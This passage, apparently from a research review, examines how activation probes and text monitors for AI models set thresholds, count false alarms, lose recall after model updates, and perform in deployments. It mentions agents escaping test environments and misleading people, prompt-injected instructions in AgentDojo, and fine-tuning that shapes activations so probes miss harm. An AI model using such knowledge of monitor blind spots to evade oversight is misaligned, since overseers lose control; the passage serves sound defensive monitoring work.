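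In all four studies, researchers tested a method they had developed themselves, usually against a constant push, so they had less reason to find the settings at which the constant push works best. Xenos and colleagues, for example, tuned two extra settings of CCS for each concept, while the standard vector had only its strength to adjust. I therefore trust the finding that strong pushes can cause loops more than the size of any method's advantage, especially since Vitenko reports loops with VERS itself.

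Both studies of conversations also chose their steering strengths using single replies. Weaker constant steering might have lasted for more turns, though with a smaller effect in the first turn. A developer can test this by choosing the strength using whole conversations and scoring the trait and fluency separately at every turn.

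## From probe scores to alarms in deployment

Developers often choose probe thresholds, like steering strengths, on single examples and then apply them to whole tasks, where one false alarm can stop an agent or send a harmless conversation to a reviewer. AUROC doesn't show how often this will happen, because it doesn't depend on any one threshold. Gao therefore tested monitors as an operator would use them, training them on one dataset, fixing their thresholds on a second and applying them to a third.

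| Data | What the monitor predicts | When it reads the activations | Negative cases for setting the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes data from McKenzie and colleagues | Whether a request is high-stakes | When the request arrives | 69 |
| LASR | Whether Llama 3.2 3B will refuse a request | Before the reply starts | 372 |
| AgentDojo | Whether a Qwen2.5 7B agent will carry out a planted instruction | Just after the agent reads it in a tool result | 100 |
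| ST-WebAgentBench | Whether a web agent will fail its task | Before each browser action | 23 |

Negative cases are those in which the monitor should stay silent.

### Counting alarms per task

An agent monitor usually checks many steps of the same task. If each check has a 5% chance of a false alarm, ten independent checks flag 40% of harmless tasks. The figure would be 5% if the false alarms always fell on the same tasks and 50% if no task had more than one. An operator who measures only the false-alarm rate per check can't tell where in this range a monitor falls.

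Gao avoids the problem by counting whole cases. In the AgentDojo test, a case is one task with one planted instruction, and the agent attempts each case ten times. An alarm on any safe attempt counts as a false alarm for the case, so the threshold depends on the highest score among the safe attempts.

Alfano and colleagues also count false alarms per transcript for Reflection AI's Beam model, because one false alarm can interrupt a harmless session. They set their threshold so that the probe flagged at most 5% of harmless transcripts in their validation data. On the test data, the probe flagged 5.4% of harmless transcripts but only 0.8% of the passages in them. An operator who saw only the passage figure would expect far fewer interruptions.

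Counting by task can also matter for detection, because steps that are each acceptable may together lead to a bad result. After incidents with a model that works on long tasks, OpenAI paused internal use of the model and rebuilt the safety system, partly around monitoring whole trajectories. This reason for looking at whole tasks applies as much to text monitors as to probes.

### Why a 5% threshold needs 59 harmless cases

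Suppose a developer scores some harmless tasks and sets the threshold at the highest score, so that only a higher score raises an alarm. The false positive rate on all harmless tasks will exceed 5% if none of the scored tasks comes from the highest-scoring 5%. With m independent tasks, the chance of this is 0.95^m, which is 5.1% for 58 tasks and 4.8% for 59. The developer therefore needs at least 59 tasks to be 95% confident that the rate is no more than 5%.

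The same calculation gives 29 tasks for a 10% limit and 299 for a 1% limit. Ten attempts at one task don't count as ten tasks, because their scores are likely to be similar. The tasks must also come from the same distribution as those in deployment, and a change of format can make the two distributions differ.

A small sample also makes the threshold higher than intended. When the threshold is the highest of 69 scores, as in the high-stakes test, the expected false positive rate is 1/70, or 1.4%. With a larger sample, the developer can set the threshold below several of the highest scores, which brings the false positive rate closer to 5% and may catch more harmful cases.

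ST-WebAgentBench had only 23 negative cases for setting a threshold, too few for either the 5% or the 10% limit. Gao's rule therefore sets no threshold, and the monitor never raises an alarm, true or false, even though the probe's AUROC was 0.874.

### What the fixed thresholds caught

The table compares a probe, a text monitor and a combination of the two on the other three tasks. The text monitor for high-stakes requests uses only words and short phrases. The other text monitors also use predictions from a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. The refusal results leave out 207 test requests that also appear in the training data.

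| Task | Monitor | AUROC | 5% setting: false alarms | 5% setting: recall | 10% setting: false alarms | 10% setting: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes requests | Text | 0.940 | 0.3% | 38% | 5.0% | 67% |
| High-stakes requests | Probe | 0.945 | 1.0% | 50% | 2.0% | 65% |
| High-stakes requests | Both | 0.957 | 0.7% | 64% | 2.3% | 74% |
| Refusals | Text | 0.907 | 3.3% | 62% | 10.5% | 74% |
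| Refusals | Probe | 0.942 | 1.8% | 71% | 6.4% | 77% |
| Refusals | Both | 0.943 | 2.1% | 71% | 7.2% | 77% |
| Planted instructions | Text | 0.786 | 2.7% | 5% | 20.0% | 58% |
| Planted instructions | Probe | 0.803 | 0% | 5% | 18.7% | 53% |
| Planted instructions | Both | 0.799 | 0% | 3% | 20.0% | 58% |

On high-stakes requests and refusals, activations clearly helped at the 5% setting. The combined monitor caught 64% of high-stakes requests, compared with 38% for the text monitor, although a stronger text monitor might have narrowed the gap. No monitor reached recall of at least 80% at both settings, which was Gao's own requirement rather than an established standard. Catching 64% with fewer than 1% false alarms could be very useful for a first-stage screen.

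The AgentDojo results are much worse. The probe in the table reads the last token of the request to the model. A second probe, which averages activations over the whole request, ranked single attempts well, with an AUROC of 0.92. But it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent carried out the planted instruction at the 5% setting, and only four at the 10% setting. It raised no false alarms at either setting. Part of the gap between AUROC and recall may arise because the AUROC is for single attempts and the recall is for whole cases. With only 38 cases, the true recall at the 5% setting could also be as high as about 9%.

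The last-token probe had the opposite problem at the 10% setting: it flagged 14 of the 75 negative cases, or 18.7%. The combined monitor flagged 20%. If the cases used to set the threshold and the test cases came from the same distribution, 14 or more false alarms would occur only about 0.2% of the time. The two sets shared the same model, software and type of attack but had different user tasks, so a fairly ordinary change was enough to raise the false-alarm rate to almost double the intended rate.

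Alarms can also be concentrated in one application, which an overall rate doesn't show. At the 5% setting, the three monitors in the table caught attacks only in AgentDojo's Slack tasks, and the text monitor's two false alarms were also in those tasks. Its false positive rate was 2.7% overall but 14% on Slack. An operator would need separate counts for each application to notice this.

The results also depend on counting ten attempts as one case. When only the first attempt at each task was used, the combined monitor caught 64% of positive cases at the 10% setting, with 12% false alarms. That comparison covers 14 positive and 34 negative cases. Both agent tests used activations from one layer of a 7-billion-parameter model, and AgentDojo covered a single type of attack. The audit is good evidence that a monitor with a high AUROC can still be useless as an alarm, but it doesn't show how often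 this happens.

Gao also found that optimising AUROC can be the wrong goal. Training a refusal probe specifically for false positive rates below 10% lowered its AUROC from 0.934 to 0.918, but at the 10% setting, recall rose from 78% to 81% and false alarms fell from 8.7% to 6.7%. This test was exploratory, and a similar attempt for the 5% setting reduced recall from 72% to 57%.

### Probes in products

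Kramár and colleagues, whose findings Google used for its misuse probes in Gemini, measured error rates on prepared test sets, so those rates don't show how often the probes raise an alarm in everyday use.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* reports that Anthropic ran its system on Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026 in a shadow deployment, which normally means scoring real traffic without blocking anything. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to a text classifier, and the system flagged 0.05% after combining the two scores. For every million exchanges, those rates would mean about 55,000 second checks and 500 refusals. The second stage therefore cleared about 99% of what the probe sent it.

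The 0.05% includes any real attacks, so it isn't quite a false positive rate, and it doesn't measure how many attacks the system missed. To look for missed attacks, Anthropic relied on human testers, who found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts. Testers found five in 569,000 attempts on an earlier two-stage system without a probe, but these counts are too small to establish a difference. The earlier system also flagged slightly less traffic, 0.036%. The clearest gain from the probe was that the new system needed only about an eighth of the computation.

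Rakuten, a Japanese technology company, uses probes to find names, addresses, phone numbers and e-mail addresses in messages to its AI agents. Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* (2025) reports that the two companies trained the probes on synthetic messages, to avoid using customers' personal data, and tested them on real ones. Probes on the features of a sparse autoencoder kept their recall much better than probes on ordinary activations. In the tests at Barclays, the performance of both kinds of probe fell about equally when the tools changed, so this advantage may depend on the task.

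Rakuten's system also limits how much the format can vary. The probes read the activations of a separate model, Llama 3.1 8B, which processes the text in pieces of at most 128 tokens. Goodfire explains that activations grow with the length of the context, which can make it harder for probes to generalise. Short pieces are probably enough to recognise a phone number, but they would miss a plan that develops over many messages. Activations from a separate model also can't show what the agent itself represents.

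Rakuten could also have used an ordinary text classifier. A small fine-tuned classifier matched the best probes at finding the exact boundaries of personal data and beat them when partial matches counted. Goodfire argues that probes are easier to extend, because a developer can add a new category without retraining the existing probes.

### After a model update

Developers regularly update a model while leaving its monitors unchanged. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) froze probes for harmfulness, high-stakes requests, personal data and refusals, then updated two models, one with 2 billion parameters and one with 7 billion. Duan counted an AUROC loss of at least 0.05 as a large drop.

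| Update | Tests with a large drop | Tests with AUROC below 0.70 afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Quantization (storing the weights with less precision) | 1.9% | 0% |
| LoRA fine-tuning (training a small set of added weights) | 43% | 14% |
| LoRA fine-tuning on a quantized model | 54% | 14% |

Probes for personal data had a large drop in performance in 57% of tests, compared with 8% for refusal probes. Two of the seven fine-tuning conditions trained the models to remove personal data from text, which may partly explain the difference. A small loss in AUROC could also come with a larger loss in recall at a strict threshold. For harmfulness probes, the median loss was 0.024 in AUROC but 10 percentage points in recall at a 1% false positive rate.

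New probes trained on the updated models recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC, so the information was mostly still there. Duan also repaired the old probes without labels. The method runs the same prompts through both versions of a model and learns to convert the new activations back into the old form. A probe counted as repaired if it regained half the lost AUROC or reached at least 0.70, and the method succeeded in all 111 cases that needed repair.

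A probe can also fail at its old threshold even if its AUROC hasn't changed. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, set thresholds to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then replaced the model with a later public version. The table gives four of their 18 comparisons, including the largest rise and the largest fall in false alarms.

| Update | False alarms compared with before | Recall | AUROC |
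|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B: base model to chat model | 15 times as many | 40% → 79% | 0.917 → 0.911 |
| Mistral 7B chat model: version 0.1 to 0.2 | About one-twentieth as many | 74% → 37% | 0.978 → 0.973 |
| Llama 8B chat model: version 3 to 3.1 | 2.3 times as many | 77% → 84% | 0.981 → 0.981 |
| OLMo 2 7B: base model to first chat version | 5.9 times as many | 71% → 90% | 0.973 → 0.976 |

AUROC changed by less than 0.006 in all 18 comparisons. The second row is the most worrying, because an operator might welcome the fall in false alarms without realising that the probe now catches half as many harmful prompts.

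In the first part of the study, updating the model at least doubled the false alarm rate in eight of nine comparisons. Most of these updates turned a base model into a chat model, a bigger change than most operators would make without retraining the probe. The second part used updates closer to routine ones, and the false alarm rate at least doubled in two of nine comparisons and fell by at least half in one.

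The prompt format also changed in the two comparisons where the rate doubled. Llama's new template adds a default system message, and the OLMo prompts went from plain text to a chat template. Shire and Kim didn't separate the effect of the format from that of the new weights, and an operator who installs such an update gets both.

It isn't clear why Duan found so many drops in AUROC when Shire and Kim found almost none. Duan's probes read the last token and were trained on at most about 600 examples, while Shire and Kim averaged activations over the prompt and used 3,200 examples. Averaging and the larger training set could each make a probe more stable. In both studies, the operator would have had to test the monitor again to notice the damage.

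### Setting a threshold for each format

Resetting the threshold is often an easy fix. Shire and Kim set aside 1,000 harmless prompts, scored them with the updated model and chose a new threshold that flagged 1% of them. In the first part of their study, this brought the average false positive rate back to between 0.96 and 1.02 times its target. The realignment method often left the rate far from its target, so a developer who uses it should still reset the threshold afterwards.

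The stored prompts must not include harmful ones. With 1,000 stored prompts and a target of flagging 1% of them, the threshold sits near the tenth-highest score, so ten harmful prompts can raise it. When Shire and Kim added ten, the probe flagged less than 2% of harmful prompts in their tests.

The prompts also need to match the traffic the monitor will run on. The results for Beam show how much the false positive rate can vary between sources at a fixed threshold.

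| Source of transcripts | Harmless transcripts flagged at the 5% setting | Harmful transcripts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Coding sessions by real users | 0.6% | – |
| Reflection AI's simulated attacks | 2.5% | 97.8% |
| Deployment data | 6.9% | 92.5% |
| Security conversations from the company Handshake | 9.6% | 98.1% |
| Agent transcripts from the company Gray Swan | 19.3% | 89.8% |

The Gray Swan figure has a standard error of 8.6 points, but the other differences are large. An operator who serves both programmers and security professionals would need to measure the rate for each group and might need separate thresholds. Alfano and colleagues already use one threshold for users' requests and another for the model's work, because the probe's scores are distributed differently on the two.

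Simulated tasks can't fully replace real ones. At the stricter 1% setting, the Beam probe caught 92% of harmful transcripts from the simulated attacks but only 73% of those from deployment data. The template also has to match the one used in deployment, because it can change what the probe reads. In tests by Hollinsworth and colleagues, for example, the default templates kept an agent's earlier reasoning for Kimi K3 but removed it for Qwen3.5 and Nemotron-3.

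The developer also needs labelled harmful examples, run through the same template and agent scaffold, to measure how many attacks the monitor still catches.

### A second check on each alarm

Even an accurate monitor raises mostly false alarms when harmful tasks are rare. Suppose 100 of 100,000 tasks are harmful, and a monitor has 70% recall and a 2% false positive rate per task. It catches 70 harmful tasks and flags 1,998 harmless ones, so only 3.4% of its alarms are correct. Blocking every flagged task would stop about 29 harmless tasks for each harmful one.

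Running a text monitor on these 2,068 tasks costs a small fraction of what it would cost to run it on all 100,000. The monitor is most useful if it makes different mistakes from the probe. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, scores from the probe and a text classifier were less closely correlated than scores from two text classifiers. Combining the probe with a text classifier also stopped more attacks than combining the two text classifiers.

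Combining monitors doesn't always help. In Gao's AgentDojo test, the text monitor and the combined monitor caught the same cases at the 10% setting. A developer should test the combination on the agent's own tasks before deciding to run both.

In 28% of harmful Beam transcripts, the first alarm came after the first harmful passage, and in another 6% there was no alarm. A late alarm can still help an operator investigate or suspend an account, but it can't prevent an action the agent has already taken.

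### What silence means

In the same example, the monitor raises no alarm on 97,932 tasks, of which 30 are harmful. When there is no alarm, the chance that a task is harmful falls from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 3,300. This is useful evidence that the task is safe, but far from proof.

The misses may also be concentrated where an attacker can find them. When Alfano and colleagues replayed attacks on Beam, the probe missed at least one successful attack for 16 of 88 kinds of harmful behaviour, so an attacker with many attempts might still have succeeded. Shire and Kim note in their review of earlier work that fine-tuning can shape a model's activations so that probes miss what they would otherwise detect.

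A monitor may raise no alarms because it is broken. An operator can check for this by regularly running known harmful examples through the live system, including examples of each kind of harm the monitor should catch. If the monitor misses many of them, a lack of alarms on real tasks is weak evidence that those tasks are harmless.

### The case for wide deployment, and for caution

Hollinsworth and colleagues recommend that developers use probes to monitor every deployment of a potentially risky model, such as one with strong hacking skills. They point to recent incidents in which agents escaped their test environments, attacked real organisations and tried to mislead people. They suspect, but can't be sure, that cost is one reason stronger monitors weren't already in place. Their probes matched or beat text monitors in most of their comparisons at a small fraction of the cost. Unlike monitors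 that read a model's written reasoning, the probes should also keep working if that reasoning becomes less informative.

However, they acknowledge that false positives may be a challenge in real deployments. They also chose their 1% thresholds using the test episodes, and Gao's AgentDojo test shows how much the false positive rate can change when the threshold is fixed in advance.

Gao's results may be too pessimistic for the strongest current models, because the agent tests used only a 7-billion-parameter model. Hollinsworth and colleagues found that every probe did far worse on the smallest model in each family. Alfano and colleagues tested a probe on the 501-billion-parameter Beam, fixing the threshold in advance and counting false alarms by transcript. The false-alarm rate on the test data stayed close to its 5% target. But that probe is meant to detect misuse by users, and its test transcripts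 came from the same sources as the data used to set the threshold, so the result may not hold for agents that misbehave on their own.

Developers can start by recording scores without acting on them, as Anthropic did in its shadow deployment. They can set the threshold using harmless tasks from their own traffic. A busy service could quickly collect the 299 tasks needed for a 1% limit, although someone would have to check that they are harmless. Developers could then send alarms to a text monitor, and allow automatic blocking only after measuring both false alarms and misses.

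Used this way, a probe adds a low-compute check and does little harm if it turns out to be weak. The risk is much greater if a developer removes a more compute-intensive monitor because the probe seems to make it unnecessary, or treats a lack of alarms as evidence that a model is safe to release.
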